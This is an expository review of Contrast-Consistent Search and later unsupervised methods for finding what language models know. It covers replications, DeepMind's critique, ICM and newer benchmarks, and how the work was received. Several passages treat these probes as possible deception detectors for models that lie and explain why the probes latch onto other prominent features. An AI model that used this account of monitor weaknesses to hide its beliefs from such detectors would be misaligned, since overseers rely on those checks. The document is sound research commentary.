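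CCS does the same in effect, because its averaged prediction is above 0.5 exactly when $p(x^{+})$ is greater than $p(x^{-})$. Only which text gets the higher probability matters, so the two probabilities don't need to sum to nearly 1. A different objective can also lead to almost the same probe. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) describes a loss that produces weights very similar to those of CCS with one setting and may be slightly more accurate with another.

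### Labels in the evaluation

CCS trains without labels, but its reported accuracy depends on them slightly, because Burns and colleagues use the test answers to choose the probe's sign. A probe that is right 45% of the time therefore counts as 55% accurate, and no probe can score below 50%. Zero-shot prompting is scored without this adjustment, so its accuracy can fall below 50% on a hard dataset.

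Suppose a probe flips a coin for each of 400 test questions. It gets 200 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Taking the better of the two choices adds the average distance from 200, which is

$$10\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 8$$

questions, or 2 percentage points. This gives the 52% mentioned earlier for random guessing. On COPA, which has only 200 test questions, the coin would score nearly 53%.

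Two or three points don't explain an average of 71.2%, but the gain can be larger because a probe's answers aren't independent coin flips. Similar statements have similar activations, and a linear probe tends to put them in the same group. Suppose that true and false statements form two loose clusters, and that half of all random directions classify 75% of them correctly and the other half 25%. The average accuracy is 50%, but using the test answers to choose which group to call true brings every direction to 75%, so this one bit of information adds 25 points to the average.

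A few labeled examples are enough to determine this bit for an accurate probe. If a probe is right on 71% of questions with the correct sign, a majority vote over 25 labeled examples would find that sign about 99% of the time. For a probe that is right on 54%, it would do so only about two-thirds of the time. Scoring both choices therefore makes little difference to the results of accurate probes but inflates those of inaccurate ones.

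The compound sentences in the paper's appendix could determine, without labels, which of the classifier's two outputs means "true". Negation can't do this, because a statement and its negation still have opposite values if "true" and "false" are swapped everywhere. But a sentence joined by "and" is true only when both parts are true, and the swap breaks that rule. Burns and his co-authors didn't try the idea. Bashkansky and colleagues later reported that it made CCS fully unsupervised, though their abstract gives no success rate.

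The conjunction test doesn't need to be very reliable on each sentence. If a probe put each compound sentence in the correct group 60% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 sentences would give the right sign about 97% of the time. The test would fail if the errors had a common cause. For example, a model might represent "cats are mammals and cats are birds" as closer to true than false because half of it is true.

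Labels also entered earlier, through the choice of training data. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, note that the original CCS paper trained only on datasets with equal numbers of each answer, and show that CCS can fail when the training questions are unbalanced. Balancing the questions requires knowing their answers, so they question whether the method is truly unsupervised.

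The normalization step may be one reason for the failure. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and 90% of the questions have the answer yes. The "Yes" texts then average 0.8 and the "No" texts −0.8. After CCS subtracts these averages, a question with the answer yes has the values 0.2 and −0.2, and one with the answer no has −1.8 and 1.8. The variance of the difference between each question's two values falls from 4 in a balanced set to 1.44, so another feature can more easily become the most prominent. If every answer were yes, the subtraction would erase the truth coordinate, because it would match the final word exactly.

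This objection seems easier to address than the one about the sign. Reversing a random half of the questions, such as asking "Is Paris outside France?" instead of "Is Paris in France?", would roughly balance the yes and no answers without anyone needing to know them. That would work only if the model handled both wordings about equally well.

### Untrained probes

Fabien Roger measured how much the training itself contributes to accuracy in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (March 2023). He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, ran each experiment with ten random seeds, and kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. He also modified the original code, which he said contained major bugs.

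He gave CCS probes their usual random starting weights, skipped the training and scored them in the usual way. On some easy datasets these random probes averaged 75%. This resembles the example of the two loose clusters, and it means that 50%, or even the coin's 52%, is too low a baseline. A random direction can beat chance on these datasets, though Burns hadn't been sure that anyone could do so with unlabeled activations.

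Burns replied in the comments that random probes were a good baseline. But he disagreed with Roger's description of CCS as better than random "but not by a huge margin", since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%. He also doubted that random probes would do so well with most models and datasets, and remembered one earlier check in which their accuracy was close to chance. Both descriptions are fair, because in Burns's example training removes most of the errors, but an untrained probe already gains 25 of the 45 points between guessing and 95%.

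A single probe trained on all the datasets was almost as accurate as separate probes trained on each, and Roger took this as support for the claim that CCS finds something the datasets share. He didn't think the result showed that the shared thing was the model's belief, and Burns agreed.

### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger then tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. Using an idea from Belrose, he trained a probe, trained a second one whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, and continued until he had 20. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, with each probe shared across all datasets, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%.

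He concluded that Burns had underestimated how hard it is to identify the model's belief. Combinations of these directions often make good probes too, so even if each of the 20 directions is either included or left out, there are $2^{20}$ candidates, or about a million. Choosing among them would take 20 bits, whereas Burns usually imagined one to three.

Burns answered that directions at right angles can still sort statements in the same way. Suppose a model has 20 activations, each equal to 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Each activation is a perfect classifier at right angles to the others, but all 20 classify every statement the same way. Roger gave a similar example himself in the comments. Burns wanted to know how many *functionally* different probes there were.

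The first two probes on UnifiedQA are wrong on 8% and 9% of the questions, so they can disagree on at most 17% and must agree on at least 83%. This supports Burns on ordinary questions. It doesn't settle whether the probes would still agree on questions that people can't answer, and his plan for GPT-n depends on those questions.

In another experiment, Roger took the average activations of the true statements and of the false ones, and removed the direction between the two averages from the data. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%. Removing the direction that CCS had found barely lowered accuracy, which is why a second probe could still succeed. Burns took this as a sign that there is functionally just one truth-like direction. He agreed that CCS in its original form doesn't find that direction geometrically, but the result made him more optimistic that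 it could with a little more work. He suggested sorting the statements with CCS, averaging the activations in each group and using the difference between the averages as a better direction.

Other commenters replied that much of this follows from geometry and would also happen with invented data. If two groups have the same average, a linear classifier usually separates them poorly. Roger agreed that this wasn't specific to neural networks, but noted that it isn't true of every dataset.

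Where the probes were accurate, runs with different random starts found similar directions. Roger considered a cosine similarity of 0.4 between two directions quite large, and two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.03 in the 1,024 dimensions he used for UnifiedQA. But 0.4 is still far from 1, so the method can return noticeably different weights each time.

### Loss on new questions

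A probe that has found something truth-like should have a low CCS loss on questions it wasn't trained on. Roger found that the test loss was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. The probes had overfitted, producing confident outputs on the training questions in ways that didn't carry over to new ones. They often classified both texts in a pair as true, or both as false.

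A probe with a high loss could still be accurate. Suppose the correct answer to a question is yes, and a probe gives 0.99 to the "Yes" text and 0.90 to the "No" text. Its loss is about 1.60, eight times that of a probe that gives 0.4 to every text. But its prediction is correct, because 0.99 is greater than 0.90.

The paper's opening figure shows yes and no answers cleanly separated on COPA, but Roger learned from Burns that it uses the training questions. When Roger repeated the analysis on test questions, he got a bump of undecided predictions in the middle. Burns acknowledged that the caption should have said the figure used training questions. He cared less about the loss itself, because he thought of CCS as a clustering method meant to get answers right, and researchers could always include the questions they want answered in the training data.

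That is a reasonable defense of the accuracy figures, but it helps less with the plan in his Forum post, which uses low loss to recognize truth-like features and confident probabilities to choose among them. A method that is badly overconfident on new questions would make both steps unreliable. Roger recommended more data or stronger regularization for anyone who wants features that really behave like truth.

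### GPT-J and newer models

Burns had mentioned trouble with autoregressive models, and Roger found one likely reason for it by adding a few words after the answer. This made no difference on UnifiedQA. On GPT-J, adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much worse at the last layer, though probes trained with labels did as well as before.

He suggested that GPT-J's last layer keeps mainly the information useful for predicting the next word. That may include whether an answer was correct when the text ends with the answer, but may not when other words follow it. CCS worked better with the added words eight layers earlier. He admitted that this doesn't explain why labeled probes could still recover the answer from the last layer when CCS could not.

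Bashkansky and colleagues also report improving CCS on autoregressive models, replicating earlier work by Belrose and Alex Mallen. They added a more demanding comparison, the "early exit" baseline, which reads the model's own answer from a middle layer. This matters because CCS can use middle layers too, so an advantage over the final answer may come from the layer rather than the method.

The accuracy of CCS remains uneven on Llama-2-7b, a later autoregressive model. Schouten and Bloem took activations from layer 16, in the middle of the network. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy, in percent, over 30 random starts for the four datasets on which CCS was least reliable.

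| Dataset | At the answer | At the period |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

The 48% for COPA would be impossible under the original scoring, so the sign must have been fixed in some other way. On SNLI, the standard deviation is 14 points, so the starting weights can determine whether a probe is useful or nearly useless. EleutherAI likewise found that CCS could need many trials to produce a good probe. Keeping the run with the lowest loss, as the paper does, should help.

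More runs probably won't make CCS reliable on COPA and RTE. Schouten and Bloem found that where CCS is unreliable, the contrast pairs don't isolate a single contrasting feature. The two answers to a COPA question, for example, can differ in many ways besides being right or wrong. These figures come from Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model, so they don't show how CCS would do on the much stronger models of 2026.

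## Whether the probe finds knowledge or another prominent feature

Burns and his co-authors write in the paper that few features of a language model besides truth are likely to be consistent under negation, which is a claim about what can satisfy the CCS loss. In the Forum post, Burns expects future models to represent only a small number of truth-like features, which is a claim about what a model actually computes. The Forum commenter who counted $2^{d}$ truth-like directions was challenging the claim in the post, but the count includes every direction with a low CCS loss, so it applies more directly to the claim in the paper. The reply, that a network has too few parameters to compute so many useful features, supports only the claim in the post.

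In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, challenged the first claim with a proof and experiments. They had spent a long time trying to build a deception detector that used CCS to compare what a model knows with what it says. Their paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, concludes that CCS and similar methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, whether or not it is knowledge.

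### Any yes-or-no property can have zero loss

Take any yes-or-no property of a question and call it $h$, with $h = 1$ if the question has the property and $h = 0$ if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability $h$ and the "No" text the probability $1 - h$. Its two penalties are

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left(h - (1 - (1 - h))\right)^{2} = (h - h)^{2} = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^{2} = 0$$

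The second term is zero because one of $h$ and $1 - h$ is always 0. The averaged prediction is $h$ itself, so the probe answers every question according to the property.

For example, let $h$ be 1 when a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats birds?" has 12 letters and "Is Paris in France?" has 15. The probe would assign probability 1 to "yes" for the first question and to "no" for the second, with zero loss.

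A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It shows that, for any probe, someone can reverse the answers to any chosen set of questions without changing a symmetrical version of the loss. If a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text, subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the averaged prediction moves from 0.85 to 0.15. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards only probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues see no good reason for that bias, so they prove the theorem for the symmetrical version. Swapping the two probabilities would also reverse the answer, and would leave the original loss unchanged.

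These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or even that a linear probe can express them, as the authors acknowledge. A linear probe can use only what the activations contain, and they probably don't contain letter counts, which are of little use to a language model. This restriction is weaker on a small training set, because a probe with 1,024 weights can usually fit almost any labeling of 300 contrast pairs. But a probe fit to an arbitrary labeling would be useless on new questions, and CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on questions it hadn't trained on.

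Something besides the loss must help steer training toward features that match the answers, since a letter-counting feature can get the same loss as knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the choice to inductive biases, meaning whatever the model, the prompt and the training procedure favor, and they know of no convincing argument that these favor knowledge. Burns had warned Forum readers, but not readers of the CCS paper, that CCS might find a truth-like feature other than the model's belief. He expected only a handful of candidates.

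### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To find out what training favors in practice, the team added distracting features to datasets from the original paper. The main results are for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters that generates text from left to right. The team trained probes from 50 random starting points and compared CCS with two methods without a consistency loss, CRC-TPC, which uses the top principal component, and k-means, which clusters data by distance.

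In the first experiment, half of the film-review prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", at random. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. CRC-TPC, k-means and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and some of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained on correct answers worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained information about the reviews.

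A Forum reader was puzzled by this result. Both texts in a pair end with the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and have a high loss. One of the authors answered that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the label before it:

| End of the text | Combined feature |
|---|---|
| positive, Banana | 1 |
| positive, Shed | −1 |
| negative, Banana | −1 |
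| negative, Shed | 1 |

This feature averages zero across the "positive" texts and across the "negative" texts, so normalization doesn't remove it. A probe that reads it gives the two texts in each pair opposite values, as the loss requires, and its final answer depends only on the added word.

Whether a label is *correct* has the same structure, since it combines the review's sentiment with the label, so it is hard to see how more normalization could block the banana feature without blocking the feature CCS is meant to find. The author said some visualizations left out of the paper supported this explanation. The reader would have been shocked if models generally represented such combinations as directions, and the author didn't claim that they always do.

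Nothing in the paper or the post would lead a reader to expect this failure. The paper treats the final word as a problem only when that word is the answer.

The second experiment was more realistic. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment, and this time CCS did so from all starting points. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

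In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the probes may have detected whether the same word appeared in both Alice's opinion and the label, rather than anything about Alice's beliefs. That would still be a failure to find knowledge, but a less interesting one, because it wouldn't involve a simulated point of view.

The third experiment rules out simple word-matching, because Alice gives no opinion on the final example. The researchers showed Chinchilla some solved examples in which Alice identifies the topics of encyclopedia entries. She answers correctly unless the topic is a company, in which case she always answers incorrectly because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the new entries were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on the company entries while doing fairly well on the others. CRC-TPC and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

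This experiment comes closest to Burns's worry about human opinion, and its results are more mixed than those of the first two. Burns had allowed that a model might represent a particular person's opinion if that person came up in the prompt, as Alice does here. But the post presents the confusion between belief and human opinion mainly as a problem for future models, and the paper doesn't mention it.

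The paper had also used a prefix of absurd answers to distract the model, and CCS mostly kept its accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that the prefix was the same for every question, so it gave the probe no new way to divide them, while Alice's stated opinions varied from review to review.

### Prompts and agreement between methods

The team also tried three natural prompts on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. With a plain prompt, the unsupervised methods did poorly on Chinchilla. They did better when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid popular myths, whether or not it also presented a fictional Professor Smith as the one answering. The differences between prompts were less systematic on other models.

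Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't matter to a method that detects truth. This is a little unfair to CCS, because Burns and his co-authors made it a condition that the model evaluates whether its input is true, and an instruction to answer carefully could be what makes it do so. In practice this defense doesn't help much, because without correct answers nobody would know which prompt had worked. Burns and his co-authors do report that accuracy varies with wording, but they present this as a point in favor of CCS because its accuracy varied less than that of zero-shot prompting.

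In every comparison in the last experiment, CCS and CRC-TPC agreed more often than independent classifiers with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent classifiers that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions ($0.8^{2} + 0.2^{2}$). This fits the earlier evidence that the consistency loss adds little. The agreement doesn't show what the methods detected, because two methods that both detected truth would also agree more often than expected if they failed on the same hard questions.

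Levinstein and Herrmann had already criticized CCS in 2023 in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features with no correlation to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method identifies truth. A LessWrong reviewer took some of their results as a sign that normalization doesn't always remove the difference between the two labels. A probe could then just detect the final word, which normalization was meant to prevent. The CCS paper includes no warning that normalization might fail.

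### How many points of view a model represents

Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem, even if they add stricter tests of consistency. Powerful models will probably be able to simulate other agents, and an agent's beliefs are consistent in much the same way as knowledge. When the team presented the paper on the Forum, five of the six authors were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment, and about 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general.

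They also reject Burns's prediction that the candidates will be few. Representing the beliefs of various political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of different superstitions helps a model predict text from the internet. A network can also represent more features than it has activations by using overlapping directions, a phenomenon called superposition. They admitted on the Forum that they had no solid evidence that there are many candidates. Their experiments show that a prompt can make one additional point of view prominent, but don't measure how many points of view a model represents across many prompts.

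The most troublesome candidates would be near-copies of the model's own beliefs. A model that computes what would follow if one of its beliefs were false might represent an agent that agrees with it about everything else. If the two differed on one question in 10,000, comparing their answers to 100 randomly chosen questions would reveal the difference only about 1% of the time. Burns's estimate that researchers might need just one to three bits to choose the right feature is not very reassuring, because even one bit can be almost impossible to get.

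His proposed test for human opinion wouldn't help here either, because it looks for uncertainty, and a simulated expert could be as confident as the model. His separate test for a simulated misaligned system wouldn't help because it assumes that the system lies deliberately, which an honestly mistaken agent doesn't do.

Another Forum reader thought the search was misconceived for models like Chinchilla. The reader argued that a model trained only to predict human text just simulates people, so it has no secret knowledge of its own for a probe to find. This resembles Burns's guess that current models represent only what a human would say. Farquhar and colleagues define knowledge more practically, as whatever information in the model makes its predictions consistently successful. By that definition, Chinchilla did have knowledge about the film reviews that the probes missed.

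### A different kind of unsupervised method

Burns, by then at Anthropic, worked on a new approach with Wen, Ankner and colleagues in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They agree that CCS often fails to find knowledge because many prominent features satisfy logical consistency. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), also requires the model to be able to predict each label from all the others.

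ICM gives a set of labels $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - I(D)$$

Here $P$ is the pretrained model's probability for label $y_i$ on example $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Labels contradict each other if, for instance, they mark two different answers to the same math problem as correct.

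Suppose there are four examples. If the labels follow a concept that the model recognizes, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to −0.42. If the labels are arbitrary and the model gives each one a probability of 0.5, the sum is −2.77, which is a lower score.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, but early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then use the labels as examples in a prompt or to train the model further (fine-tuning).

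ICM abandons Burns's earlier principle of avoiding model outputs, because the probabilities in its score are exactly such outputs.

But ICM works much better than CCS on the benchmarks that Wen and colleagues chose. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the layer and sign most favorable to CCS.

| Benchmark | Task | CCS | ICM | Training on provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Judge solutions to math problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (benchmark labels) |
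| TruthfulQA | Judge answers to misleading questions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (benchmark labels) |
| Alpaca | Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdsourced labels) |

The comparison with CCS isn't quite even, because ICM's figures come from fine-tuning the whole model and CCS trains only a small probe. The Alpaca result is useful, but it isn't evidence of knowledge that people lack, because the correct answers on its test set are majority votes by four people. It shows that ICM came closer to a human consensus than training on single human judgments did.

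A fourth task addresses that question better. The model had to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while ICM was right about 80% of the time, which matched training on the correct labels. If ICM had found only what people would say, its accuracy should have been about as low as theirs. Burns had complained in 2022 that there were no good tests for superhuman knowledge, and this task provides one, though only for a narrow skill.

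Wen and colleagues also used ICM labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code. An earlier summary of the project reported that a smaller assistant they had trained, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

Logical consistency again mattered less than mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues credit with most of ICM's success. Removing logical consistency made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. It was essential on Alpaca, however, because without it ICM almost always gave every example the same label.

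That doesn't fully answer DeepMind's objection, because knowledge isn't the only thing that makes labels predictable from one another. If a prompt gives Alice's opinion, a model that has seen a few labels that follow her opinion could easily predict the rest. ICM should favor whichever concept the model can most easily recognize in the labels, which may not be truth.

Wen and colleagues showed the opposite problem with a task they designed so that ICM would fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because this preference is unrelated to how the model understands poem quality. They say that people still have to describe the task and check that the model has understood it as intended. The contrast-consistent search paper and the Alignment Forum post also assume that the model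 already represents the concept researchers want to find.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods, including ICM. Its main result is that they succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. That is encouraging for questions that people answer well in the training text, but less so for questions where people are wrong or have no answer.

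### Simpler methods and harder tests

In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods close most of the gap that ICM had closed. Fabien Roger, who had tested CCS in 2023, was an author of both studies. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labeled example came within a percentage point of prompts with correct labels. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on the model's zero-shot answers after removing contradictions was nearly enough.

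The TruthfulQA result may also be partly inflated. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, ICM's consistency rule for that dataset used information about which answers share the same correct label. If a question comes with four false answers, the rule requires all four to get the same label. A model that recognizes one as obviously false then labels the other three correctly without having to judge them.

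Shrivastava and colleagues also couldn't reproduce ICM's results with its official code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. Other researchers told them they had similar trouble. Wen and colleagues, who had been suspicious of their own results, report that a co-author independently replicated them with different code. On the blog-post task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, which leaves less hidden ability for ICM to bring out. Their figure is about ten points higher than the ICM study's, perhaps because the prompt format differed.

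All these benchmarks are fairly easy for unsupervised methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder ones in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using Llama 3.1 models. They tested CCS, CRC-TPC and several other methods, but replaced ICM with repeated prompting, in which the model's answers from one round serve as examples in the next. Their earlier work had found that repeated prompting produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute than ICM.

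When a prompt for a math problem said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 points when the prompt had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when its tense was changed. So some distractions affect CCS and the other methods more than others do, and someone else's opinion seems to be an especially strong one.

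In another test, the researchers used political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many principal components. This problem goes beyond what Burns warned of in the post, because political leaning isn't anyone's view of what is true. Methods that trained a probe on easy, labeled number comparisons also sorted more by political leaning, so a few labels known to be correct don't solve the problem.

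Canavan and colleagues suggest that these results occur because political leaning is more salient to the model than accuracy. This explanation risks being circular, because they infer which feature is more salient from which one the methods find. Researchers would need another way to measure salience to predict a failure in advance.

In 2024, Laurito and colleagues proposed addressing this problem by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. In the banana example, every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster has the value 1 on the combined feature, so subtracting the cluster's average removes that feature. Whether the label is correct still varies within the cluster, so subtracting the average doesn't remove that information. Canavan and colleagues tried this method in some side experiments and didn't think it changed their conclusions. Combining several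 probes, or adding easy labeled questions to the CCS training, helped only in some cases.

When every solution in the training set was correct, CCS did much worse than with balanced data. This fits with how normalization works, since subtracting the averages should remove truth when the data are unbalanced in this way. The same should happen when every solution is incorrect, but CCS then did as well as with balanced data or better. The researchers call this surprising, and it shows that normalization can't fully explain the harm that imbalance does. Neither the paper nor the post warns about imbalance.

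The last test is directly relevant to Burns's plan for telling belief from human opinion. Canavan and colleagues mixed math problems with political claims about what should happen, which have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the math and uncertain scores to the politics. They measured how much of the variation in each method's scores came from the math problems. A share of 50% would mean that the two kinds of text contributed equally. No unsupervised method reached 60%, even though some ranked the math solutions well.

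Some methods just separated the math problems from the political claims, which differ so much that Canavan and colleagues call the mixture unrealistic. But the test in Burns's post depends on a probe giving probabilities near 50% when the person it represents has no answer, and these methods were often confident when there was no answer to give. The test relies on calibrated probabilities and on questions without a clear-cut answer, both of which the paper had listed among its future work.

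## How the paper and the post were read, cited and judged

In January 2024, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan reviewed Burns's post for LessWrong's annual review, in which members reassess posts that are more than a year old. Farquhar and colleagues had published their objections to CCS about a month earlier. Chan spent about eight hours on his review, roughly half of them rereading the paper and earlier research, and had more to say about the paper than about the post. He warned that probing wasn't his specialty and that he was relying on other people's experiments.

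Chan recalled that the paper had attracted a lot of attention from alignment researchers. OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, called it "Very Dignified Work!" Yudkowsky uses "dignified" for efforts that improve humanity's chances of survival, however slightly, so his praise did not necessarily mean he expected the method to work. Chan had expected it to fail, and the positive results surprised him.

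### Chan's case for the post

Chan called the post "substantially more nuanced" than the paper. He pointed out that Burns warns in the post, but not in the paper, that a probe might find some feature other than truth. He especially liked the lists of what the paper does and doesn't show, which he thought neither exaggerated the evidence nor played it down. He wanted more safety researchers who publish in academic venues to write companion posts like this one.

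Chan found the paper "somewhat misleading in its presentation". He thought a reader of the abstract and introduction could easily conclude that the consistency loss produces the results, while he was fairly confident that the contrast pairs do. He also objected that the paper mentions only briefly that the test answers are used to decide which of the probe's groups is the true one, which he felt weakens its repeated claims to use no labels. He had at first thought that a later experiment dealt with this problem, and he stared at the numbers for about five minutes before realizing that the experiment only varied how many contrast pairs the probe trained on.

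Chan wondered how much accuracy CCS would lose if researchers chose the sign on the training questions instead. An accurate probe should lose very little, since a few labels are enough to determine the sign. Colleagues had also told Chan that a fairer baseline significantly lowers the headline numbers, although he thought the results generally held up. He hadn't run any code to check.

Chan's only specific complaint about the post was about Burns's surprise that anyone could beat chance with unlabeled activations. He noted that the paper's scoring rule guarantees at least chance accuracy for any classifier. That is true, but the rule barely raises the accuracy of random guessing. The success of Roger's untrained probes on easy datasets is a better reason to doubt that the result was so surprising.

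Chan was probably too generous to the post in one respect, since it leaves out the paper's qualifications about the misleading prompts. A reader who skipped the paper because of Chan's ranking would overrate the test that used those prompts. The post is, however, more careful than the paper about what the probe has found and whether the result will apply to future models.

The revised preprint, which came out about two months after Chan's review, still lacked the companion post's warning about human opinion. Someone who found the paper through the conference website would have had no particular reason to look for a post on the Alignment Forum. A sentence in the paper's list of limitations would have reached both that reader and Forum members.

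Chan still thought the paper had made significant contributions. In a draft, he credited it with introducing the idea of discovering knowledge without supervision, but readers of the draft persuaded him that it had mostly popularized an existing idea, though one that was new to many academics. The paper also helped convince him that researchers should try the simplest method first, even if it looks certain to fail, because how it fails can be informative.

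He drew a narrower conclusion about truth. He thought the results suggested that something truth-like is prominent in models on many simple datasets and that a linear probe can find it. But he guessed that language models have no single direction for truth, and he doubted that linear probes could solve ELK in the worst case. He thought experiments were needed to determine how well such directions match the truth in ordinary cases. He didn't think the original version of CCS was a particularly promising way to extract knowledge from a model. He gave the post a high rating, but not the highest.

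### Whether the results carried the ideas

A commenter on Chan's review thought people's reactions to CCS mattered as much as the two texts. The commenter wrote that many readers had "dramatically overrated" the empirical results, misunderstood what the researchers had done and why the method worked, and expected it to work in many cases where it doesn't.

The commenter called the post's ideas somewhat original and the post the best presentation of such ideas at the time, but thought the ideas became far more popular than they otherwise would have because readers had such a favorable impression of the experiments. If this is right, the misunderstandings that Burns's careful list of caveats was meant to prevent helped make the ideas popular.

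This claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how the post would have done without the paper. The discussion under the post is compatible with it. Most commenters argued about the plan for future models and hardly mentioned the accuracy figures, perhaps because the plan interested them for its own sake, or perhaps because they took the figures for granted. Christiano did question what the comparison with zero-shot prompting showed, but even he remembered the result as better than it was.

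Another participant agreed that people had overrated CCS, but no more than other work that "went viral" among alignment researchers. The reply was that misconceptions about CCS had done more lasting damage, probably because its ideas held up. People soon forget a popular result if the idea behind it fails, but if the idea survives, they keep citing the result as support for it.

Researchers disagree about how well the ideas held up. Chan thought Burns had made a strong case for studying unsupervised methods, but the DeepMind team was much more pessimistic about methods based on consistency. The general proposal to look for knowledge without labels has lasted better than the specific plan for choosing among features.

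A different commenter offered three reasons why CCS became so popular, and described them as speculation. The first was that the ELK report was still new and exciting. It had come out a year before the preprint, so readers could still remember it and had had time to notice how little experimental work there was on it. If interest in ELK helped CCS, the post probably did more than the paper to connect the two, because it introduces the ELK problem near its start.

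The second reason was that CCS looked like interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Interpretability was arguably the leading approach in alignment research at the time, and Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research had invested heavily in it. One reader objected to the label and preferred "model internals research", because training a probe to separate true statements from false ones doesn't give a person much understanding of the model. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't contradict the explanation, since a paper can benefit from the popularity of a field it only loosely fits.

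The third reason was that CCS gives "truth" a clearly explained mathematical form. LessWrong grew up around the study of human rationality, and the commenter suggested that its members wanted that study to help with alignment as well. This reason has the best independent support of the three, because it fits Emmons's report that other researchers credited the consistency loss and hardly mentioned the contrast pairs. The loss is a short formula that looks like a law of logic, while the pairs look like routine data preparation, so people who liked CCS for its formula would probably remember the loss better than the pairs.

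### Where the misunderstandings came from

The paper's wording is the best-documented source. In the abstract, Burns and colleagues explain CCS by the logical consistency of the direction it finds, the same explanation that Emmons kept hearing. They also write that CCS can "recover diverse knowledge", although the experiments can't separate knowledge from human opinion. They end by calling the results an initial step toward discovering what language models know, which presents the method as early-stage but doesn't suggest that the probe might be finding something other than knowledge.

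Two further details support this explanation. Chan read the paper closely and still misunderstood the sign choice at first, and the caption to the opening figure didn't mention that it showed training questions. These details don't show how common such mistakes were, but the text made both mistakes easy, whatever the reader's hopes for alignment.

The paper may also have encouraged people to expect too much of CCS in new settings. The DeepMind team took up the paper's suggestion of lie detection and spent a long time trying to build a deception detector. They hadn't necessarily misread the paper, which presented that use as untested, but their effort shows how attractive the suggestion was.

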